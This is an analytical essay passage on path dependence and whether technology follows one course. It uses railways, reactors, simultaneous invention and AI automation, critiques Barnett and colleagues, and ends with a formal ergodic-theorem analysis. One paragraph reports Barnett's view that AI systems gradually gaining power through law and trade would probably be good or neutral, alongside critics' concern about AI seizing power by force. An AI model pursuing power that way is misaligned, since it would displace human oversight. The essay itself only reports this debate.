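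British coal wagons are a harder case for the critics. Railways there hauled coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Margolis and Liebowitz cite research by the economic historian Va Nee Van Vleck, who defended the wagons as an efficient way to make small deliveries. But Puffert reports later work by another historian, Scott, who found that few customers benefited from small deliveries. Larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. However, the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Larger wagons came only after the state nationalised the railways and the mines. The loss was substantial, but whether it counts as third-degree path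 dependence depends on what it would have cost to reform the property rules sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas as the coolant, or use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate although experts considered it inferior to other technologies. The US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

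According to Puffert, the American government wanted to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War, and it cared more about doing so quickly than about finding the best design. Engineers then learned from each light-water plant they built, which made the same design the sensible choice for the next one. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International endorses Cowan's account and notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate.

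This case is better evidence of an open choice than the keyboard is. There were serious rival designs, the deciding pressure came largely from outside the technology, and learning by building is a clear form of increasing returns. It is weaker evidence of a costly mistake. Cowan argues that the other designs might have turned out better with the same amount of development, but they never received it, so their performance records can't settle the question.

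The reactor case also differs from Arthur's model because a navy and a government made a few large early decisions, whereas Arthur assumes many adopters who each have little influence. This fits Sterelny's view that contingency often comes from institutions that concentrate decisions. But the people in charge did not necessarily have leverage over the future of electric power, since admirals choosing an engine for a submarine were solving a different problem. David finds that the pioneers in all the well-known cases likewise acted deliberately and for good reasons of their own, but did not foresee the larger system that others would build around their choice.

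David concludes that where positive feedback is strong, governments can try to delay committing to one technology until people know more about the alternatives. This policy does not require governments to predict which technology is best. Waiting deprives the present generation of the benefits, and David would weigh that loss against the value of what people could learn in the meantime.

### A standard and a society

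The keyboard, gauge and reactor cases all concern the form a technology took. Offices could have typed letters on the Ideal keyboard, and trains carried freight and passengers on all six American gauges. A gas-cooled reactor would have supplied the same kind of electricity to the same grid. None of these cases shows that a different standard would have changed who held land or power, or what kind of state developed. Page calls keyboard layouts "significantly less than a minor footnote" in the sweep of history. David also warned that his keyboard story was only an illustration and could not establish how much of the world works this way.

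Technological lock-in is weaker than long-term lock-in, which greatly reduces the number of long-run futures that remain likely. Technological lock-in lasts only as long as the surrounding incentives do. David gives the example of the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission undermined an established system of regulation from the 1950s onwards and the break-up of AT&T eventually followed. Even a standard that lasts for centuries may leave nearly every other feature of society free to change.

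The keyboard dispute does not show that bad social outcomes are temporary. Margolis and Liebowitz expect people to escape inferior techniques because somebody can profit by arranging the escape, but they limit that argument to markets. Slavery was not a voluntary transaction, and for much of history people did not choose their governments. Subjects who would be richer without a despot cannot write an enforceable contract that pays him to leave. The two economists allow that an inferior arrangement might last a very long time under such conditions.

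## The argument that technology follows a single course

People who believe that technology follows a single course can accept everything that Puffert and David say about railway gauges and keyboards, because they think chance settles only such details, while physics and competition settle everything important. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to check their examples.

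They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Whatever anyone chooses now, they expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". Their argument has five premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
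2. Inventors who know nothing of each other often arrive at the same invention, soon after it becomes possible.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies.
4. Bans fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides.
5. AI that can do all human work offers such an advantage, and AI that works by itself will outcompete AI that only assists people.

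They conclude that the full automation of work is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

Few people dispute the first premise, but it rules out only some sequences of inventions and leaves more than one possible. In *Technocalvinism*, the longest published reply, Luke Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites. He argues that people still choose among the inventions within their reach, since they can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful. The second and third premises have to show that people make the same choices, and the last two have to show that they cannot refuse AI.

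### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through the solution. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on 14 February 1876. The American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) connected this idea with Gould's thought experiment, writing that if technology converges as evolution sometimes does, a replay of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

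The sociologist Robert Merton stated the hypothesis more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and his co-authors quote Merton's view that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, but their own argument relies almost entirely on the first condition. The second leaves more room for contingency, because social needs and scientific fashions help decide which problems attract attention.

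A list of examples cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, but *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that tried to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein models in a shared database, about 2.9 per cent of proteins involved independent discovery. The figure for American patents was far lower, at 0.02 per cent. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which Clancy compares with about 6.3 million successful applications.

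Clancy used the figures for papers to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped a project. If somebody else has a chance *p* of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/*p* years.

| Chance of rediscovery in each year | Chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
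| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

The bottom row is Clancy's guess for important discoveries, which attract more competitors. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. He concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not.

Major inventions do look more robust. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the engineer and writer Brian Potter examined about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list of those with a profound and lasting effect. For 105 of them, he found that someone else had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, had made a serious attempt, or had succeeded. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each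 other. The rate hardly varied between kinds of invention, or between the early and later decades. But Potter found no second effort of any of these kinds for 85 of the inventions, so single inventions are hard to treat as rare exceptions. Some of the 85 may have had rivals who left no record.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the same invention. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams had invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Howells and Katznelson replied in *Rebuttal Finale* that a series of "related but different inventions" is not simultaneous invention. A court had upheld James Watt's steam engine patent against an earlier patent, and on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011) they took this as proof that Watt had invented something different. Patent law draws fine distinctions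 between inventions because courts have to decide who owns what. Someone asking whether Britain would have had efficient steam engines without Watt may treat two engines as equivalent even if a court would distinguish them. Lemley's examples are therefore better evidence about whether a technology would have arrived than about what form it would have taken.

Independence is also hard to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to harden rubber with heat and sulphur, but Hancock apparently began only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's product, so he might never have started without Goodyear. Potter tried to exclude such cases but expects he made some mistakes.

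A sample of inventions that people made also omits those that nobody made. In another essay, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter notes that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. He suspects that waits of this length may be common. Drago gives a more extreme example, a geared machine for tracking the heavens that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Such delays are evidence against the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible, but not against the claim that they appear eventually.

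Simultaneous inventors also usually share a scientific background. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry and hoped to sell to similar industries. Their case shows that aluminium would have become cheap even if one of them had never worked on it. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the outcome was stable under a small change to the past. The case does not show whether it was stable under a large one, such as a nineteenth century without modern chemistry.

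Wars have separated scientific communities long enough to give some evidence on whether technology follows a single course. When the First World War cut off journals and conferences between the two sides, the share of citations that went to enemy scientists fell by 85 per cent. Research that Clancy describes found that the two sides' topics, as measured by the titles of their papers, grew less alike in each year of the war. They stopped diverging afterwards but did not fully converge again. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when, around 1990, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Yet the opening of the Soviet Union had rather little effect on the total output of mathematics and its citations. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have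 crossed the border all along, or that both sides may have found them independently.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

The peoples of the Americas lived apart from those of Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years, so their history is a better test of what a large change to the past would do. Barnett and his co-authors point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, planned cities, money, a king, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve the problems societies face.

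Most of these similarities are real, but two need correcting. The essay credits both societies with standing professional armies, whereas the Aztecs called up most of their soldiers from among the commoners for each campaign. It also mentions that both used the concept of zero. Mesoamerican peoples invented it independently, but the Spanish got it from India through Arabic mathematics. Because ideas had travelled across Europe, Asia and North Africa for thousands of years, the fair comparison is between two internally connected regions, the Old World and the Americas, rather than between two independent kingdoms.

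The two regions also differed greatly. The Americas had no iron smelting, animal-drawn ploughs, gunpowder or ocean-going ships. The Incas kept the records of a large empire on knotted cords and, as far as anyone knows, had no writing. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, but people in Mesoamerica used it only on small figures, which Drago describes as toys. They had no carts or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a nearly straight raised road more than sixty miles long.

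The usual explanation is that Mexico had no large animals to pull a cart. Drago is not convinced, because people could have pushed handcarts and wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Even if the explanation is right, it only partly supports the single-course view. The wheel would have been much less useful in Mexico than in Spain, so both societies may have chosen efficiently, but the most efficient technology would then depend on which animals were available. Horses once lived in the Americas but died out there around the end of the last ice age. If they had survived, American transport and warfare might have developed very differently.

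The number of cases is also small. If large farming societies had only a 70 per cent chance of developing kings and tax collectors, and the two regions developed independently, both would still have them 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Finding the same institutions in both regions is evidence that they were likely, but does not show that they were inevitable. Smaller regions add some cases, including several in which people took up farming independently, but they add exceptions too. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own.

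States, iron and the wheel did eventually spread to nearly all of those regions, in most cases through conquest, trade and imitation. An outcome can therefore become universal either because every society reaches it independently or because one society reaches it and the others then have to change. The argument about AI depends on the second process, which does not require societies to be similar beforehand.

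### Bans and substitutes

Opponents of inevitability often cite technologies that people have declined to use. Barnett and colleagues answer that these technologies had substitutes or would have taken a long time to bring benefits. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it could burn coal and gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons, which several countries acquired despite efforts to limit their spread, a more relevant case. They write that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it shows little because cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

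A commenter on a reply to the essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised another case that bears on the premise. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners would have gained enormously from it.

| Technology | Restraint | Nearest substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Heavy regulation | Coal, gas and hydroelectric power | Construction nearly ended |
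| Human cloning | Prohibition and disapproval | Ordinary reproduction | No known use after about a generation |
| Silk-making | Chinese secrecy | Other fine cloth | Near-monopoly towards the west from about 100 BC until some time between AD 200 and 600 |
| Industrial machinery | British export ban, early nineteenth century | Hand production, which cost far more | Smugglers took designs abroad |
| Strong encryption | American export controls and pressure for government access, 1990s | Weak encryption | The controls collapsed within five years |

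The pattern fits the fourth premise fairly well. Encryption was especially hard to control because anyone could copy the software over the internet at almost no cost. The silk case shows that a "delay" can last several centuries, which is longer than most states last. The people who lived through it never saw the inevitable outcome.

The printing press fits this argument less well. Barnett and colleagues write that Catholic monarchies tried to limit the press through licensing and censorship but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. These governments still allowed printing, and presses operated in Catholic cities throughout the period. Protestantism gained hardly any lasting following in Spain and Italy, where the authorities policed both books and belief. The press spread across western Europe, but its effect on religion varied with what rulers did. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslim printers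 did not begin to publish Turkish books until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much of that delay came from prohibition and how much from weak demand.

Drago objects that the argument shifts between two claims. In the section on invention, technologies appear almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but in the section on control, only those with a decisive advantage are inevitable. He also calls the second claim unfalsifiable, because a technology counts as decisive only if people adopt it, and so no case could count against the rule.

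That objection would succeed if adoption were the only evidence of an advantage, but a historian can also estimate how much a technology would have raised output or military strength, and how soon, before asking whether anyone managed to refuse it. Barnett and colleagues begin to do this when they distinguish cloning from encryption by how quickly each brings benefits. However, they do not say how large or how quick an advantage has to be, and they chose their cases as examples rather than sampling systematically.

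Drago's example of renewable energy shows a different weakness. Solar power once cost far more than fossil fuel. Governments subsidised it to limit climate change, manufacturers learned by producing more of it, and its price fell until it could compete. Barnett and colleagues might reply that energy is a field with many substitutes, where they expect people to have a choice. But solar power became a good substitute only because people had paid for its development. Whether a dangerous technology has a substitute may depend on what people funded decades earlier, and to that extent people can change the condition that the fourth premise describes.

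### Military and economic competition

A society that would prefer to do without a technology may still adopt it because its neighbours have. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe based a theory on this, which he called military-economic adaptationism. It is a form of competitive selection in which groups that adopt an advantageous technology or institution outgrow or conquer those that do not, or are copied by them.

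Societies differ in their techniques and institutions, for whatever reasons, and some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war. Weaker societies then lose territory and people, or their rulers copy the stronger ones to avoid that fate. After this has happened enough times, nearly all the surviving societies have the advantageous features. This can happen even if nobody wants it and most people dislike it. An individual's resistance can affect which society falls behind, but it doesn't prevent the overall result.

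Some evidence supports the part of the mechanism that works through fear. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders speed up the adoption of technology to make their countries less vulnerable to attack or coercion. According to PoliSciData's summary of the research, countries adopt new technologies faster when power is divided among more states, and changes in the balance of power come before changes in the rate of adoption. This is the order one would expect if competition caused adoption, but other changes in world politics could have affected both.

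Dafoe did not claim that this happens everywhere. He thought that scholars who stress human choice and those who stress technological pressure can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. A researcher who studies one factory over ten years will see managers and workers bargaining over how to use a machine, while one who studies a continent over three centuries will see that most of the societies without such machines have disappeared or acquired them. Losos found the same dependence on the level of detail in his lizards.

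For competition to drive technological change, rivals must also be in contact. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan was largely at peace from the early seventeenth century and closely restricted foreign contact, and its weapons changed little for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and industry. A stronger group can also shelter a weaker one from competition. The Amish, a religious community that rejects much modern technology, live inside a state that defends them. Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, uses them in *Water Above the Ocean* to argue that a technological outcome can be delayed for a very long time, as water can stay frozen on a mountain before it reaches the valley.

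How soon a country feels the pressure depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2. The first will take about 71 years to become twice as rich as the second. If it grows by 10 per cent a year instead, it will take about nine. These figures are invented, but they show why the fifth premise matters. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to raise growth so far that any nation without it will quickly fall far behind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects a slower contest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* discusses his view that the balance between the United States and China will depend on how well each spreads AI through its economy "over many decades". On Ding's account, a country that took a few years longer to develop a system might lose little if it then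 spread the technology well.

Kulveit questions whether competition must continue in its present form. He writes that humanity does not act as a single agent today, but that its capacity to coordinate has been growing, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. The shogunate did something similar on a smaller scale, since one government controlled all the potential rivals. An agreement on AI would have to include every country able to build the technology, and would need a way to detect anyone who broke it. The argument for inevitability depends on a forecast that such coordination will not happen, which may be reasonable but does not follow from physics.

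Competition also selects only for what makes a society richer or stronger, so anything that has little effect on wealth or strength can vary indefinitely. Keller compares the countries that left the British Empire. He thinks Britain was bound to lose its larger colonies, but they became independent in different ways and did not reach the same end state. The United States fought a war, Canada and Australia gained independence slowly, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions of refugees. India still has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and Keller traces the unusually strong protection of free speech in the United States to the priorities of the 1780s.

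### Tools or autonomous agents

The fifth premise covers the form of AI as well as its arrival. To illustrate it, Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that cleans by itself. A cleaner with better equipment still has to be in every room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. Tools that assist people may sell well while AI is limited, but in the long run the person becomes the bottleneck.

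Drago thinks that AI built to assist people could remain competitive for much longer. He proposes systems that learn one person's knowledge and values and act only for that person, cheap models that small firms can run on their own machines, and very powerful tools for narrow fields of science. Such products would have many individual customers, so their makers could quickly learn from use how to improve them, much as the makers of solar panels did. He also warns that the opportunity may close. People need incomes to buy tools that keep them employable, so the market for those tools will shrink if automation removes enough of those incomes first.

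This resembles Page's account of path dependence through exclusion, in which one technology makes its rival less valuable. The two kinds of AI also compete for the same small number of skilled researchers. An early lead could then decide which one wins, but only if their long-run merits are fairly close. If autonomous systems eventually do every job better and more cheaply than a person with any tool, the case is more like Page's petrol car, which he expected to overtake its rivals in almost every replay. Drago gives reasons to think the gap in merit will be small but does not measure it, and he admits that both futures are speculative. His case also rested partly on how badly autonomous agents performed in 2025, and the advantage this gave human-assisting tools shrinks as agents improve.

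The history of AI suggests that the technology could have taken other forms, at least in the short run. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described what she called the hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was the neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting connections between many simple units. Researchers had the main methods for training such networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, turned out to run them much faster. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did comparable work with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

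Without a large market for video games, neural networks might have taken much longer to succeed, and researchers might have put more effort into other kinds of AI. Hooker also worried that chips designed specially for neural networks would make it harder to test unrelated ideas fairly. This is the same feedback that favoured light-water reactors. But neural networks might still have succeeded eventually, because fast parallel chips have many uses and somebody would probably have built them for another purpose. The history is good evidence that the timing and order of research were contingent, but weaker evidence that AI could have settled permanently into a different form.

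Drago makes a similar point about more recent decisions. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago believes that such choices brought advanced AI forward by decades. Barnett and colleagues, however, estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that this step was closely tied to the supply of chips. It doesn't rule out Drago's claim, because the demand for those chips and the decision to spend so much on one model also had causes.

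### What a delay could change

Even if full automation is coming, its timing may affect what kind of society it produces. One commenter on Kulveit's post compares two ways of stopping a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. The car stops whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall, but the passengers care which happens. Another commenter argues that the purpose of delay is to give people time to change crucial details of how they develop the technology.

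A pause in AI development would only delay the technology if developers later resumed the same plans, under the same rules and with the same knowledge. It could change the technology's course if developers used the time to find a safer design, if governments passed laws they would not otherwise have passed, or if a different developer took the lead. The last possibility is the usual argument against pausing alone, since a less careful developer may take the place of the one that stops. To judge a particular pause, one would therefore have to compare what developers built afterwards with what they had intended to build, and look at what their rivals did in the meantime.

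Barnett's own writing suggests that full automation leaves much undecided. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, he told another commenter that he did not expect automation to leave large numbers of people destitute, because they could live on welfare payments, investments, charity or support from relatives. Drago doubts that people whose work is no longer needed could count on such support. He points to states that live on oil revenue, many of which have treated their citizens badly. Both men describe a fully automated economy with the same technology, but in Barnett's version nearly everybody lives well, while in Drago's most people depend on rulers who have little reason to help them.

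Barnett also distinguishes between AI systems that seize power by force, which he considers bad, and systems that gain it gradually through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. He thinks that a violent seizure is unlikely, that a pause would do little to prevent it, and that faster medical progress could save billions of lives. If he is right about all three, a pause could lead to many avoidable deaths while barely reducing the risk of a violent seizure. His critics mainly dispute the second claim. They think that how people develop AI, and how much they understand when they do, will affect whether it takes power by force or gains it gradually.

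## Criteria for several possible end states

Barnett and his critics disagree about whether the way people develop AI can change where society ends up. Examples alone won't settle this, because each side can find cases that support its view. A general criterion for when a process can have more than one long-run outcome would help. Page takes one from the ergodic theorem, a result in probability theory that he thinks students of history have neglected.

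The theorem is about processes that move between states. A state here is a description of the present that includes everything bearing on what happens next. The theorem has three conditions:

1. There are finitely many states.
2. The rules stay the same, so the chance of moving from one given state to another never changes.
3. Some route leads from every state to every other, however roundabout or unlikely.

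If all three conditions hold, the long-run distribution is unique: the process spends the same share of its time in each state wherever it began. The theorem therefore rules out equilibrium dependence but not outcome dependence, since one event can still affect the next. Anyone who claims that history matters forever has to say which condition fails.

A process can have a unique distribution without settling down. Page gives the example of the quarters that the US Mint issued for the fifty states, in the order they joined the Union. If the Mint repeated the series forever, each state would get one coin in fifty, wherever the series began. But a collector who knew the starting point could still name the state on the thousandth coin. The starting point has no effect on the long-run average but still determines the outcome at each date. For that effect to fade, the process must also not cycle,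 meaning that it must not return to any of its states only at fixed intervals.

### A society with two conditions

Suppose a society can be in state A, in which many families own land, or state B, in which few do. Each decade, a society in A has a 1% chance of moving to B, and a society in B has a 2% chance of moving to A. All three conditions of the theorem hold, and there is no cycle because the society can stay in either state for any number of decades.

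In the long run the society spends two thirds of its time in A, the share at which moves in the two directions balance (2/3 × 0.01 = 1/3 × 0.02). But its starting state matters for a very long time. A society that began in A is more likely to be in A than one that began in B, and the gap between the two probabilities shrinks by only 3 per cent a decade. After *n* decades the gap is 0.97ⁿ, so it takes about 23 decades to halve.

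| Decades since the start | Chance of being in A after starting in A | Chance of being in A after starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 18% |
| 23 | 83% | 34% |
| 50 | 74% | 52% |
| 100 | 68% | 63% |

Even very long persistence does not prove that there are several end states. If a historian followed many such societies for 300 years, 74 per cent of those that began in A and 55 per cent of those that began in B would never have left their starting state. She might well conclude, wrongly, that A and B were separate end states, although the long-run pattern is the same for all the societies.

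Now suppose that the landowners in B secure their position so completely that the chance of leaving B falls to zero. Societies in A still move to B at the old rate, so half of them have moved after about 69 decades and 99 per cent after about 460. B is now the only end state, and history affects only how soon a society reaches it. The theorem's third condition fails, since no route leads from B back to A, but a failed condition only makes several end states possible. Irreversibility alone therefore does not prove that there are several.

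If the chance of leaving A is zero as well, the starting point determines the end state. Pollock (2008), in *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems*, illustrates the contrast with a metal arm on a pin. If the arm hangs vertically, it always ends up in the same position, but if it lies on a perfectly flat surface, it stays wherever somebody puts it. He asks whether technological change and human history resemble the hanging arm or the flat one.

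A society that has just acquired a transformative technology usually begins in neither lasting condition. The model can represent this with an added unsettled condition, C, from which a society moves to A with probability 0.03 a decade and to B with probability 0.01. If no society can leave A or B, three quarters of societies end in A and one quarter in B. Which one a society ends in depends entirely on what happens during C, which lasts 25 decades on average. People who describe the early years of a technology as a critical period are assuming something like this. The assumption requires two conditions that are hard to leave and one that is easy to leave.

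### Changing rules and long horizons

The rules of a real society also change, which breaks the theorem's second condition. Societies with different pasts could still converge if a change, such as a shift in the climate, altered everyone's chances in the same way regardless of what they had done before. The past is more likely to matter when an event changes the rules for what follows, as when a government that wins one election rewrites the electoral law. Page suggests that this is one meaning of a "lever point" in history. If the chance of leaving a state shrinks fast enough over time, the effect can also be much the same as if that chance were zero.

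It is difficult to show that the third condition fails, because historical evidence can hardly ever establish that no sequence of events, however improbable, leads from one state to another. But the distinction between a tiny chance and none may not matter in practice. If a society had a one-in-a-million chance each decade of leaving whichever of two states it was in, the theorem would imply that its starting state was irrelevant in the long run. Yet after 10,000 years, 99.8 per cent of the original gap due to the starting state would remain. Page makes a related point about processes with very many states, where the recent past may be a better guide than a long-run distribution that takes a very long time to emerge.

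The useful criterion is whether at least two conditions would each last through the period someone cares about. A and B in the first example could be separate outcomes for a person planning for the next two centuries, but not for a person concerned with the next ten thousand years.

### Questions to ask of a technology

Historians almost never know the probabilities, but they can look for the features that would make them high or low. Five questions cover most of the ground:

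1. Were there at least two feasible outcomes?
2. Would each have sustained itself once it was in place?
3. Does competitive selection favour one of them?
4. Can later shocks undo the difference?
5. Does the difference survive at the level of detail that matters?

The best evidence that an outcome was feasible is that somebody achieved it, as engineers did with gas-cooled reactors. Alternatives that nobody achieved are easy to imagine, so a historian who proposes one should be able to describe a route to it that starts from what people at the time could do.

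An outcome sustains itself only if some mechanism makes leaving it difficult or unattractive, as happened with railway gauges. An arrangement that survives only because nobody has yet challenged it is more like condition A in the first example. Both outcomes need such a mechanism, because if only one has it, societies will drift towards that one, as they do when only B is irreversible.

Two outcomes may each be stable within a society but unable to coexist for long. If one makes its society richer or stronger, the competition that Dafoe described can remove the other from outside. In *Revised-Path Dependence*, Bednar, Page and Toole (2012) study a mathematical counterpart in which a present event can revise an earlier result, much as a conqueror may impose his law on provinces that once chose differently. In one version, each new outcome converts one randomly chosen past outcome to its own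 type, and eventually all of them are identical. For a broader class of such processes, they prove that there is only one equilibrium if the random draws favour one type over the other. An advantage that looks minor in any one generation can therefore rule out an end state that would otherwise be possible. Several end states are most likely where the alternatives compete about equally well, or where nothing forces them to compete.

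Shocks such as wars, plagues and new inventions can move a society out of a condition it would never have left by itself. Their frequency matters as much as their size. A practice that survives ordinary politics but collapses in any major war will not last long on a continent that has a major war every century. A later technology may also make the earlier difference irrelevant, as when word processors removed the problem of jamming type bars, which had shaped the QWERTY layout.

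Whether the inquiry is worthwhile depends on whether the possible end states differ in more than detail, since two outcomes can meet every other criterion and differ only in railway gauge.

### Conditions that economists can measure

Economists who study where people live have turned several of these questions into conditions on measurable quantities. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago produce more than a sixth of American output on less than 1/160 of the country's land. Allen and Donaldson (2020) note in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* that New York began as a Dutch trading post, Los Angeles as a Spanish settlement for 44 people, and Chicago at a river mouth known for its wild garlic. The cities may owe their size to natural advantages or to the accident of early settlement.

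In their model, each generation chooses where to live, and three forces affect the choice. People have personal reasons for preferring different places, which spreads them out. Living among many others may raise productivity, but it also makes housing scarce. Finally, the previous generation leaves things behind, such as houses and know-how, that make a place more attractive to the next. Let *d* stand for the strength of the spreading force, *c* for the net effect of the people who live in a place now, and *h* for the effect of those who lived there a generation ago. Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, a simplified version of the model, derive these conditions:

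- If *c* is less than *d*, the economy follows a single stable course from any given starting point.
- If *c* + *h* is less than zero, there is only one steady state, whatever the geography.
- If *c* + *h* is greater than zero but less than *d*, some geographies have several steady states.

The sign of *c* + *h* matters because a steady state has to sustain itself over generations. A town that grew by accident will shrink again if its larger population makes it less attractive after both effects have occurred, but it may keep what it gained if the larger population makes it more attractive.

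The simplified paper gives an example with rough values. Existing estimates put the total gain in productivity at up to 0.08, so a place with 1 per cent more people is up to about 0.08 per cent more productive. Scarce housing contributes −0.33 now, but because houses last, they contribute +0.33 a generation later. With the highest productivity estimate, the sum is 0.08, just above zero, so several steady states are possible.

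Whether several end states actually occur depends on the geography, including how easily people can move. Suppose two towns have identical natural advantages, and the equation uses the rough values and a published estimate that makes *d* about 0.3. If, when the towns were equally attractive, one child would move for every two who stayed, the towns end up the same size whatever their history. If only one would move for every ten who stayed under the same conditions, an even split is unstable. One town ends up about seven times as large as the other, and early events determine which.

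In the model, too, an economy with only one steady state can take centuries to return to it when it is near the point at which a single course is no longer certain, so a long-lasting effect does not prove that there are several steady states. Allen and Donaldson found this kind of persistence when they fitted the full model to American data from 1800 to 2000, covering 4,975 locations. They paired places that had similar populations in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and simulated a chance swap of their productivity in that year alone. In the median location, a shock that cut the population by 10 per cent in 1900 still left it about 4 per cent smaller in 2000.

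They then ran the simulations far into the future. The swaps permanently changed where people lived across much of the plausible range for the inherited effect, but the changes eventually faded across the rest of it. Two centuries of detailed records for thousands of places were thus not enough to establish whether the American economy has one long-run pattern or several. Historians of agriculture or industry usually have far fewer cases and much poorer records, so they should expect to be even less certain.

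Whether several end states are possible also depends on the level of detail. *Understanding Regional Dynamics* (Osawa, 2025), a preliminary draft, analyses an idealised version of the same model and finds stable courses only when activity gathers around a single centre. If that result holds more widely, history may determine which city becomes the centre but not whether there is one. The location could still matter a great deal, since many of the alternative patterns in Allen and Donaldson's simulations differed in long-run welfare by a factor of almost two, presumably because some sites suit a large population much better than others.

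### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons, which many governments had strong reasons to want, are a test case for the five questions. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (quoted in RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening*, 2021). China tested its first bomb the following year, and President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, the committee warned in January 1965 that the world was fast approaching a "point of no return" in controlling that spread.

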